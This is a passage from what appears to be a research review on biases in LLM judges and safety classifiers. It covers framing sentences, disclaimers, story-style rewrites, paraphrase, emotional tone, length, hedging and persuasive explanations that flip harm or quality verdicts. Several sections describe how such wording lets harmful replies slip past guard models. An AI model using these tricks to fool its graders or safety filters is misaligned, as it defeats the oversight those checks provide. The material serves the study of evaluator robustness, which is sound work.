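The errors were concentrated in certain subjects. The token refusal changed 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 28 verdicts on disinformation and 15 of 34 on sexual content, but none of 17 on malware. The course preface changed 14 of Llama Guard 4's 40 verdicts on privacy and none on malware. These groups are small, but the researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends in more easily with harmful prose than with code. An average flip rate could therefore be misleading for a judge that mostly rates one kind of harm.

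The rates also depended on which model had written the reply. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate with the token refusal was 8% on replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 26% on those from Llama 2 7B and 39% on those from Vicuna-13B. The same phrase could therefore improve one model's safety score more than another's. Weaker models may write replies that are less clearly harmful, so more of the verdicts on them would be borderline and a small credit for refusing could change them.

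The prompted judges were small or mid-sized models, so these results don't show how frontier models would have done. The replies came from four models that were two generations old, and a length limit cut off about 60% of them mid-sentence. The nine handwritten passages are also a small sample of what models write around their answers.

Claude 3 Haiku's 67 points in the earlier study and Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.4% come from different tasks, so they don't show that newer judges have solved the problem. Claude 3 Haiku chose between near-identical replies without a rubric, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled single replies with a rubric. The newer model might still use an apology to choose between near-identical replies.

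### Commentary and false claims

In *Style Over Substance*, the passages that make a claim of their own had the biggest effects, changing 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The passages that add only commentary, including one added to refusals, together changed 2.1% and 1.7%. They changed no more than 0.6% of any other language-model judge's correct verdicts.

The larger figures for GPT-4o-mini include errors, even if a refusal counts as a claim that can change a message's meaning and not as a matter of style. The judge's rubric explicitly covered replies that refuse and then comply, but the judge failed to follow that instruction in a fifth of the cases it had previously got right.

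The objection is stronger for Llama Guard 4, which applied its own built-in policy and was not given the rubric. A policy could reasonably allow some material in a security course that it would forbid elsewhere. But the only evidence of a course was a sentence in the reply itself, and the user's harmful request, which was also in the guard's input, hadn't changed. The verdicts still look like errors, although they are better described as overreliance on an unsupported statement than as a preference for a certain tone.

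The figures of about 2% are the better guide to how much ordinary differences in tone affect a benchmark, though even they are tentative. The strongest commentary passage, a reflection on the ethics of the request, moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts towards safe and 5 towards unsafe, an imbalance that could be chance. The larger figures are relevant to replies that contain a false description of their own content, whether by accident or because someone wants to get past a filter.

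### When a disclaimer makes the judge stricter

Disclaimers can also push verdicts toward "harmful". When Zhou, Ye and colleagues put a disclaimer in front of harmful replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten that it had missed in their original form and made no new mistakes. A passage imitating the model's reasoning about safety produced the same ten-to-none result. Results this one-sided would rarely occur by chance.

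Perhaps the added text made the danger easier for the judge to detect. A disclaimer stressing that an action is illegal is some evidence that the reply describes an illegal action. But as with Llama Guard 4 and the moralising ending, the researchers tested only harmful replies, so they can't rule out new false alarms on harmless ones. Medical and legal replies would be a sensible place to look, since they often include careful disclaimers and are usually harmless.

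Openings that promise compliance can also mislead judges. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that prompted judges tend to overrate the harm of replies that contain only a cheerful promise of a step-by-step guide. Zhou, Ye and colleagues put a comparable promise in front of complete refusals, and no language-model judge changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts, though the keyword matcher got every one of these refusals wrong. Language-model judges may handle the refusals better because the text after the promise contradicts it, whereas an empty reply gives them nothing else to assess.

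A disclaimer can also affect a harm rating when the model being tested adds it unprompted. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson, without permission. Two models refused the request in English but answered it in Telugu, and one of them listed a procedure followed by a short section on ethics. The judge rated this reply acceptable and cited the ethics section as its reason. Nobody graded the same reply without that section, so the judge's explanation is the only evidence that the section changed the rating.

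### The same content in another style

A reply's whole style can also change without an added apology or disclaimer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 replies, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. In one example, a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes ornate prose about shadowy figures. When people labeled the rewritten replies, their labels matched those for the originals at least 99% of the time in every style.

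Four safety judges then graded all the versions. The story form made three of them miss more harm:

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories | Safe replies wrongly flagged, original | Safe replies wrongly flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
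| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The same three judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories. They seem to have become more willing to call anything safe, rather than worse in every respect at telling harmful replies from safe ones. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way.

There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one counts for 2 percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of them when they were written as stories, which is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard missed 5 more. Even if no replies changed in the other direction, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

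Rewriting alone doesn't explain the result, because the same model also wrote the bulleted lists, and every judge's accuracy rose by one or two points on those. A better objection is that a story may be less useful to someone planning harm. The human labels were only harmful or safe, so a reply could have become vaguer and less dangerous while keeping its label. The missed replies are still errors for a yes-or-no filter, but a judge that scores harm on a scale might be right to give the story a lower score.

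Much smaller changes in wording can also affect verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models from three families on ordinary paraphrases. Paraphrasing changed a guard's label less than 1% of the time when the guard had been confident that the text was safe, but 36% to 75% of the time when it had been confident that the text was unsafe. Several of the higher rates are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few texts were in the confidently unsafe group, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The imbalance is still worrying for a filter, because rewording most easily overturned the verdicts that should have blocked a text.

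Stable verdicts can also be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote each of 300 replies about matters such as loans and hiring in ten ways, varying their enthusiasm, hedging, formality, structure and length. They measured how often a judge gave the same answer across versions. GPT-4o-mini's answers on whether the reply was safe matched 98.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

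GPT-4o-mini called nearly every reply safe, which helps make it look the most robust of the three judges, because a judge that always gives the same answer can't be inconsistent. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.13, Gemini 0.34 and Claude 0.65, which puts Claude ahead of GPT-4o-mini instead of behind it. The judges ran at default temperature, so some of their inconsistency may be random, and the pooled results don't show which kind of rewrite caused it.

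The judges also assessed whether each reply gave enough warnings, a question to which disclaimers are directly relevant. Command A's answers matched across rewrites only 66.9% of the time, compared with 86% to 97% for the other five judges. One reply predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence. Gemini rated the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe, partly because it lacked a disclaimer, which the English version also lacked.

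## Politeness, warmth and emotional tone in ethical ratings

If a judge of ethical quality gives credit for sounding kind, a model can raise its score without giving better advice, and courteous bad advice may outrank blunt good advice. The evidence on this is mostly indirect, because the main experiments on tone use maths answers or general chat, and the experiments on moral questions put the emotion somewhere other than the reply.

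Politeness, warmth and expressed emotion are distinct features of wording. Politeness is the use of courtesies such as "please" and "thank you for asking". Warmth is concern for the reader, as in "that sounds like a hard week". Expressed emotion is the writer's display of feelings such as delight, anger or fear. Politeness and warmth can occur separately, as in a polite but cold letter from a bank or a warm but rude message from a friend. Warmth may be part of treating someone well, as with the condolence in the earlier example, but a "please" seldom matters much.

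Papers on judges tend to use the term "sentiment bias" for several different edits. In CALM, Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues illustrate the bias with a wrong answer that calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Both test expressed emotion, and neither isolates politeness or warmth.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, use the same label, "sentiment", for something close to the opposite. For their positive sentiment edit, a language model added a few "objective, neutral, and scholarly terms" to an answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then scored the answers from 1 to 10. Across nine sets of questions, the edit raised its average score by between 0.02 and 0.34 points, from a baseline of 5.84. The researchers advise against interpreting differences below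 0.15, which leaves four sets with a clear effect, all of them tests of factual knowledge. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes and probably the closest of the nine to ethics, the score rose by 0.10. This is some evidence that a small judge gives higher scores for academic vocabulary, but the edit didn't test whether judges give higher scores for kindness.

### Two results that seem to conflict

JudgeBiasBench suggests that emotional wording sways judges fairly little. Its tone test uses 397 pairs of chat replies to measure the bias sensitivity rate, the share of correct preferences that emotional wording overturned. Among general-purpose judges, the rate ranged from 3.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, except for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 22.3%. Seven reward models scored between 4.7% and 14.9%.

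In a study from November 2026, the same kind of cue appears to be one of the worst sources of bias. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compares two ways of building a judge. A conventional language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a block of noise and refines many positions in it together. It can in principle read two answers in both directions, interpreting the first in light of the second, and the researchers thought this might make it less prone to bias.

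They matched three diffusion judges with three conventional ones of similar ability:

| Diffusion judge | Conventional judge | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Published benchmark scores |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | Nemotron-3-Super | Size, design and release date |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Same underlying architecture |

All six judges took nine of the CALM tests, giving 75,766 verdicts in total. The tone test used 150 pairs of answers to maths and science questions, with the four emotional rewrites from CALM. The prompt didn't allow ties, so the judges had to choose one answer. They also judged each original pair a second time to measure the noise floor.

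On average, judges kept 72% of their verdicts after an emotional rewrite of an answer. With fake citations, they kept 71%. In six of the other seven tests, they kept at least 82%. The seventh test spoils the better answer's reasoning, so a good judge should change its verdict. When judges changed a verdict after an emotional rewrite, they moved away from the emotional answer 97% of the time.

Random variation can't account for much of this. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on repeated maths and science pairs, and the three steadiest gave the same verdict 98 or 99% of the time. The way a model generates text doesn't seem to be important either. The diffusion judges kept about 4 percentage points more of their verdicts in the tone test, but most of their advantage across the nine tests came from the pair of judges that included Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent judge. The two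 Gemma judges, which differ mainly in how they generate text, had almost the same overall robustness (87.9% and 87.7%).

To check the judges' accuracy, Casu and colleagues also had people compare 120 pairs of ordinary answers. They left out one annotator who often disagreed with the rest. The remaining five agreed only moderately, and the best judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Those pairs didn't include the emotional rewrites, so people might have rejected the same answers the judges did.

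### Most judges dislike emotional answers

The two results are consistent if judges tend to penalize emotional wording. JudgeBiasBench adds emotional wording only to the worse reply, so penalizing it can't cause an error.

Ye and colleagues reported the two placements separately for six judges from 2024, so their results show both sides. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, and the last column gives the average across the four emotions.

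| Judge | Better answer made cheerful | Better answer made sad | Better answer made angry | Better answer made fearful | Worse answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 | 73 | 63 | 75 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 66 | 76 | 65 | 2 |
| GLM-4 | 23 | 69 | 62 | 73 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 39 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 27 | 69 | 72 | 76 | 9 |

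When the worse answer was emotional, the judges changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts, close to the range for most general-purpose judges on JudgeBiasBench. When the better answer was sad, angry or fearful, five of the six judges changed their verdict more than 60% of the time. The same judges changed at most 3% of their verdicts on repeated, unaltered pairs. Claude 3.5 would therefore rank among the most robust judges in one test and among the least robust in the other.

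These separate figures are better evidence of dislike than the 97% in the newer study. If the emotion always sits on the answer that a judge has already chosen, any change of verdict has to be a move away from it. Casu and colleagues don't break their figure down by placement, but GPT-4o's results suggest that it is about what one should expect. GPT-4o changed 58% of its verdicts when the better answer was emotional and 2% when the worse one was. If it had initially chosen the better answer every time, the share of changes that moved away from emotion would be

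58.3 / (58.3 + 1.8) = 97%

The effect also seems to have lasted. Averaged over both placements, the six judges from 2024 kept 69% of their verdicts and the six in the 2026 study kept 72%, though this is only a rough comparison because the panels contain different kinds of model. More capable judges don't seem to be less susceptible, since ChatGPT, the weakest of the 2024 group, kept the most verdicts (80%).

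The rewriting itself may have made the answers worse. Clumsy rewriting would produce the same lopsided pattern as a bias against emotion, because usually only damage to the better answer can change a verdict. The cheerful version partly controls for this, since the same model wrote it under similar instructions. It changed 20 to 39% of verdicts, and the other three emotions changed far more for most judges. Rewriting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, unless good sad answers are harder to write than good cheerful ones.

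It may well be harder. A fearful explanation of a sum can suggest that the writer doubts the result, and an angry one can insult the reader, as in the CALM example about the price of two cars. A judge could reasonably mark such answers down if the rubric rewards clarity or respect. A better control would use the neutral paraphrase suggested earlier, along with versions in which the anger isn't directed at the reader and the fear isn't about the answer.

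Some judges seem to favor emotional replies. In the JudgeBiasBench tone test, four models fine-tuned for grading had bias sensitivity rates of 21 to 51%. One of them, JudgeLM-7B, chose the better reply only 49.6% of the time before any edit, so its 24% rate may just reflect guessing. Prometheus-7B-V2.0 provides stronger evidence, because it was right on 65% of the original pairs and then lost 51% of those correct verdicts when the worse reply was made emotional. Tests of small specialist judges should therefore check for bias toward emotional replies as well as against them.

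These results give little support to the idea that general-purpose judges score more cheerful replies higher. Cheerfulness usually lowered an answer's score, though less than sadness, anger or fear did. Applying this finding to ethics would be risky, because emotion is irrelevant to a maths answer. A judge might give a lower score to a reply that shows no feeling towards someone who has just confessed to hurting a friend.

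### Emotional material around the case

Besides the reply, an ethics judge often reads a system prompt (the standing instructions for the model), a description of the case and perhaps a whole conversation. Emotional material in any of these could affect the verdict even if the reply is neutral.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from experiments on people, some of which suggest that pleasant smells make shoppers more helpful and lawnmower noise makes passers-by less helpful. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty.

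The researchers then placed each story before three kinds of moral question. In the first, a model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, and the word "Later" separated the story from the case. In the second, a model judged an everyday action good, acceptable or wrong. In the third, it read a long post from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and decided who was at fault. For the second and third kinds, the story went into the system prompt. The four main models were GPT-4.1 and three small open ones, and the researchers measured the change in the probability that each model gave to each answer.

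In the clear-cut choices, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, they lowered the probability by no more than 9 points in any model. At least 20 of Llama's 30 points therefore came from adding a story of any kind, and only the rest can be due to the story's emotional tone.

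The second task gives stronger evidence about emotion. It is also the closest to ethical rating, because the model judges what someone else did. Unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than a neutral story did. Pleasant stories tended to shift verdicts towards "good", but less strongly. On the long forum posts, stories changed some probabilities by up to 28 points, but not in a consistent direction across models. In the choice task, pictures had effects similar to those of text, but weaker.

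In the formula for bias given earlier, a reply's tone belongs to Z, the irrelevant features of the reply, while these stories belong to C, the context. Stripping emotional language from replies before grading them would therefore do nothing about an upsetting passage elsewhere in the judge's prompt. A developer who grades many conversations in one long prompt might find that the judge rates a conversation more harshly when it follows a distressing one. Shaw and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could easily check by grading the same conversation after a distressing one and after a dull one.

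Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and for two of the small models the effect grew. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering also made little difference. In one case, after a story about an unclean roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and used this to predict what the person would do. That inference is reasonable for predicting how someone will behave but not for deciding what they ought to do, so some of the movement in the choice task may come from confusing prediction with advice.

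GPT-4.1's ratings shifted less than those of the small models throughout. The researchers didn't test the strongest models because they needed access to output probabilities and had limited computing power, so the largest figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for those models.

### Emotion that belongs to the case

Emotion can also be part of the facts of a case. In one dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the reader can save them only by killing the gang's leader. The researchers wrote versions of 138 such dilemmas that vividly describe the suffering that breaking the moral rule would relieve, with phrases such as "terrified screams", while keeping the available actions and main outcomes the same.

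They put these dilemmas to 22 models, asking each one 60 times with varied wording and answer order. They also tested versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or replaced strangers with family. Across the three kinds of change, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the emotional versions moved people 10.5 points in the same direction.

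The models' shift here isn't clearly a bias. A description of terror indicates how badly the hostages are suffering, and many moral theories count suffering as a reason to act. That makes this shift different from one caused by a smelly room.

The size of the shift also doesn't reliably show whether a model responds as people do. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the models' judgments most. For the emotional versions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B. With so few dilemmas, the two lower correlations could easily be due to chance, but they give no reason to think those models were following human reactions.

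### Testing polite and blunt advice

None of these experiments compares ethical-quality scores for polite and blunt versions of the same moral advice. They also don't test harmful advice worded courteously or sound advice worded rudely. A fairly small experiment could test all of these.

Suppose a man scratches his neighbour's parked car, nobody sees, and he asks a model what to do. Four replies combine two pieces of advice with two manners:

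| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | *a*: "Thank you for asking. Please tell your neighbour today and offer to pay." | *c*: "Thank you for asking. Please say nothing and park somewhere else from now on." |
| Blunt | *b*: "Here is the short answer. Tell your neighbour today and offer to pay." | *d*: "Here is the short answer. Say nothing and park somewhere else from now on." |

The openings keep the polite and blunt versions the same length. The recommendation is also equally firm in both, which is easy to get wrong because English speakers often hedge to be polite. "You might perhaps consider telling your neighbour" is more polite than "Tell your neighbour" but is also weaker advice.

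A judge scores each reply separately from 1 to 10. Using the letters for the scores, the average effects of manner and substance are

politeness effect = [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)] / 2

substance effect = [(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] / 2

Subtracting the substance effect from the politeness effect leaves *c* − *b*, the score of the polite bad advice minus the score of the blunt good advice. The polite bad advice therefore scores higher exactly when the politeness effect is larger than the substance effect.

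Suppose a judge scores polite good advice *a* = 9, blunt good advice *b* = 7, polite bad advice *c* = 4 and blunt bad advice *d* = 3. On average, politeness adds 1.5 points and substance adds 4.5, so blunt good advice scores 3 points higher than polite bad advice. If the bad advice is replaced with second-best advice, such as leaving an unsigned note with some cash, the scores might be *a* = 8, *b* = 6.5, *c* = 7 and *d* = 5.5. Politeness still adds 1.5 points, but substance adds only 1, so the polite second-best advice scores half a point higher than the blunt best advice. A test that used only very bad advice as the alternative would miss this, so the experiment needs some close cases.

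The difference (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*) is also worth reporting. If it is negative, courtesy raises ratings more for bad advice than for good advice, which would suggest that it partly hides the bad advice's flaws. If it is positive, courtesy raises ratings more for good advice, and the judge may be treating it as a bonus for replies that are already sound.

Whether these effects count as bias depends on the rubric. If the rubric covers only the recommended action, the politeness effect should be zero. If it reserves up to one of ten points for manner, an effect of 1.5 points is at least half a point too large. Running the experiment under both rubrics would show whether the judge can ignore manner when told to. Having people rate the same replies under the same rubrics would show whether they are swayed too.

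More rows could cover warmth, emotion and rudeness. A warm version could begin "That must have been an awkward moment", and an emotional one "I'm so upset to hear this". A rude version might add "as any decent adult would know" to both the good and the bad advice. Each needs comparing with a plain version, because a judge could score polite replies above rude ones by rewarding courtesy, penalising rudeness or both. The maths results suggest that anger would lower scores more than cheerfulness would raise them, but that is only a guess until someone runs the test on moral advice.

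The test needs many scenarios because a judge's ratings may depend more on manner in a bereavement than in a parking dispute. If the politeness effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 200 scenarios would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 points. Four replies per scenario would require 800 gradings for each judge and rubric, plus repeats to measure random variation in the scores.

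To test a judge of harm, a tester can replace the bad advice with dangerous instructions and the good advice with a harmless answer. The tester would then count how many harmful replies the judge changes to "safe" when they are made courteous, and how many harmless ones it changes to "unsafe" when they are made rude.

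## Length, hedging and confident justification

Longer replies often contain more information, and writers who sound confident often know the answer, so a judge may reward length and confidence even in a poor reply. The risk from length depends on what the judge is rating. Longer replies mislead many judges in general comparisons, but extra words had little effect in the main experiment on harm.

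### Length in general comparisons

In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested length and confident wording by increasing each in the worse of two chat replies and reducing it in the better one. The table gives the share of correct preferences that each cue overturned (the bias sensitivity rate).

| Judge | Length | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 9.0% |
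| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 45.5% |
| Seven reward models | 12.5–38.2% | 6.3–28.1% |

Length impaired the judgments of DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo more than any of the other eleven cues did. Some of this effect may reflect real changes in quality, because shortening a good reply can remove something useful. The researchers dropped 209 of the 500 length pairs, more than for any other cue, because Gemini-2.5-Pro disagreed with the human ranking after the rewriting. Either the rewriting often changed which reply was better, or the extra length swayed Gemini-2.5-Pro too.

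Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from content. In 50 pairs, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one reply short, so the longer reply was more complete. All five judges chose the longer reply at least 88% of the time.

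GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seem able to tell padding from content, but the evidence is fairly thin. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance, and a reply that breaks off halfway is easy to spot. Padding can make a reply look either thorough or long-winded, so Lukassen and colleagues tested it on both the better and the worse reply.

A developer who already has labelled pairs can run a rougher check without rewriting anything:

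length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

The formula comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images. The formula's weakness is that the two groups contain different questions, so one group may be harder. The same study also found that a benchmark can overstate the accuracy of a judge that prefers informative answers. Judges scored above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but just above chance when that share was raised to 50%.

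### Length in harm comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had Command R reword each reply at greater length while keeping its meaning. Lengthening one model's replies shifted its win rate by less than 2.5 points with every judge. On near-identical pairs, seven of the eleven judges preferred the shorter version overall. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it by 25 points and Mixtral 8x7B by 22, while the strongest preference for the longer version was 8 points.

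The researchers argue that earlier studies found a preference for long replies because those studies lengthened replies in ways that could also improve them. A longer answer about tax may cover an exception that the short one missed, and a judge of usefulness should reward that. But lengthening each of ten chemtrail tweets doesn't make them safer and could make them more persuasive, so some dislike of the longer version may be reasonable.

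Two features of the experiment could also have made the effect of length look small. First, the judges' instructions included a worked example in which a list and a wordier version of it were equally safe, so the judges had seen the right answer to almost the same test. They had no such example for apologies. Second, the win-rate test lengthens all of a model's replies, harmful or not. If extra words made refusals look safer and harmful replies look worse, the two effects would partly cancel. Reporting the results for refusals and harmful replies separately would show whether this happened.

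### Expressions of doubt

The most detailed evidence on stated doubt comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced EMBER, a benchmark built from answers that people had marked right or wrong. The researchers collected the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 expressions of doubt that language models used most often, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4o then added these to the answers. In one item, the words "I'm not sure, but" now came before the correct answer, 53. People checked that the changes hadn't made any right answer wrong or wrong answer right, and fixed awkward wording.

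In the first part of EMBER, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of 844 correct answers from GPT-4 that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain answer | With certainty | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
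| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |

When answers expressed doubt, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 percentage points and Llama-3-8B's by 47, although both models could have compared the answer with the reference. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they expressed doubt. The models may have reasonably misunderstood some of the expressions. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer" sounds like a refusal, even when an answer follows.

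In the second part, judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one. Expressing doubt in the right answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Expressing doubt in the wrong answer raised their accuracy to 96.2% and 94.1%, respectively. Adding certainty to the wrong answer made all five judges slightly more accurate. These judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so a confident answer gained mainly when the other answer expressed doubt.

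People showed no such pattern. Three groups of three people checked the same 100 items, with each group seeing a different version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on answers that expressed certainty and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt. The test is too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have been obvious.

The penalty for hedging could change which model looks better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's replies, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Few real models hedge so often, but training a model to admit uncertainty could still lower its score.

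The JudgeBiasBench figures suggest that confident wording has less effect on later general-purpose judges but often sways models fine-tuned for grading. It overturned 5.9% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's correct preferences and 68.4% of Prometheus's. Because the researchers changed both replies, these figures can't show whether a judge favored the confident reply or penalized the less confident one. EMBER's separate conditions would be worth repeating on current judges.

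Confident wording may have more influence when it describes the verdict itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers gave judges notes about work the judges were checking. A note that asserted a particular failure moved verdicts more as its wording went from "might" to "definitely".

### When doubt is the better answer

EMBER's questions have known answers, so its judges should ignore any doubt an answer expresses, but a judge of ethical quality often needs to take that doubt into account. Suppose a woman has heard a rumour that a colleague is stealing and asks whether to report him. "Report him today" is firmer than "You may be right to report him, but first find out whether anyone saw it." The second reply is fairer to the colleague and more honest about how little she knows. A judge that treats hedging as GPT-4o did in EMBER might mark it down.

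Some developers treat hedging as a merit. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) awards up to 4 points for language that recognises nuance, uncertainty or the limits of the speaker's view. It gives little or no credit for filler that doesn't limit the claim. That distinction is sensible, but a judge may find it hard to apply, since the rubric's own examples include "I think" and "it depends", which a model could learn to add everywhere.

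A better criterion is whether the level of doubt fits the case. A tester could write firm and hedged versions of the same advice for the rumour about theft and for a carer who asks whether to steal from a patient. The hedged version is better for the rumour, and the firm one for the carer. A judge that rates honesty about uncertainty should therefore change its preference between the cases, while a judge that reacts to wording will prefer the same style in both.

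Research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. This gives people some protection against empty confidence, but a model judge usually lacks this protection because it grades each reply once, without information about how the advice turned out.

Some evidence suggests that judges mistake tentative wording for weakness, but the examples may have other explanations. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of simulated job interviews, Llama-3.1-8B gave the lowest score to a candidate who answered a question about feedback with "I try to take it constructively." The researchers suspect that "I try to" sounded unconfident, but the judge's stated reason was a lack of detail, which is also a fair criticism.

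### Plausible explanations

Good reasons should count in a reply's favour, but a judge may accept a wrong answer because the reasons given for it sound good. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with 14 judges that can read images.

Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers used 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and varied only the explanation. One version had no explanation. The others had a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning produced with the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives average rejection rates.

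| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. But the judges also made fewer mistakes on right answers, so it is unclear whether the justifications made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer.

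Cai and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to study perception. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

*d′* = z(*W*) − z(*R*)

*c* = [z(*W*) + z(*R*)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. A lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily.

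The average rates give *d′* = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46 with no explanation, and *d′* = 0.61 and *c* = −0.84 with a plain justification. The judges became much more lenient, but their ability to tell the answers apart hardly changed. The researchers also calculated both measures for each judge and found the same pattern. The average *c* fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while *d′* rose by at most 0.09, which could be chance.

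That is still a poor result for the judges. If they had checked each explanation against the image, they should have counted false claims against the wrong answers, and *d′* should have risen. Overall accuracy barely shows the problem because it fell by less than 2 points. The judges made more mistakes on wrong answers, but fewer mistakes on right ones largely offset them.

The effect of an explanation depended on its content and on the judge. Generic text with no specific support made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while the open models rejected about 20 points fewer.

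Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the judges' errors. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered that rejection rate to 77%.

The same formulas help to interpret EMBER. Doubt made Llama-3-8B reject more of GPT-4's correct answers, but it also raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 46.8% to 87.2%. The judge became much stricter, with *c* rising from −0.86 to 0.60, and somewhat less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, with *d′* falling from 1.56 to 1.08.

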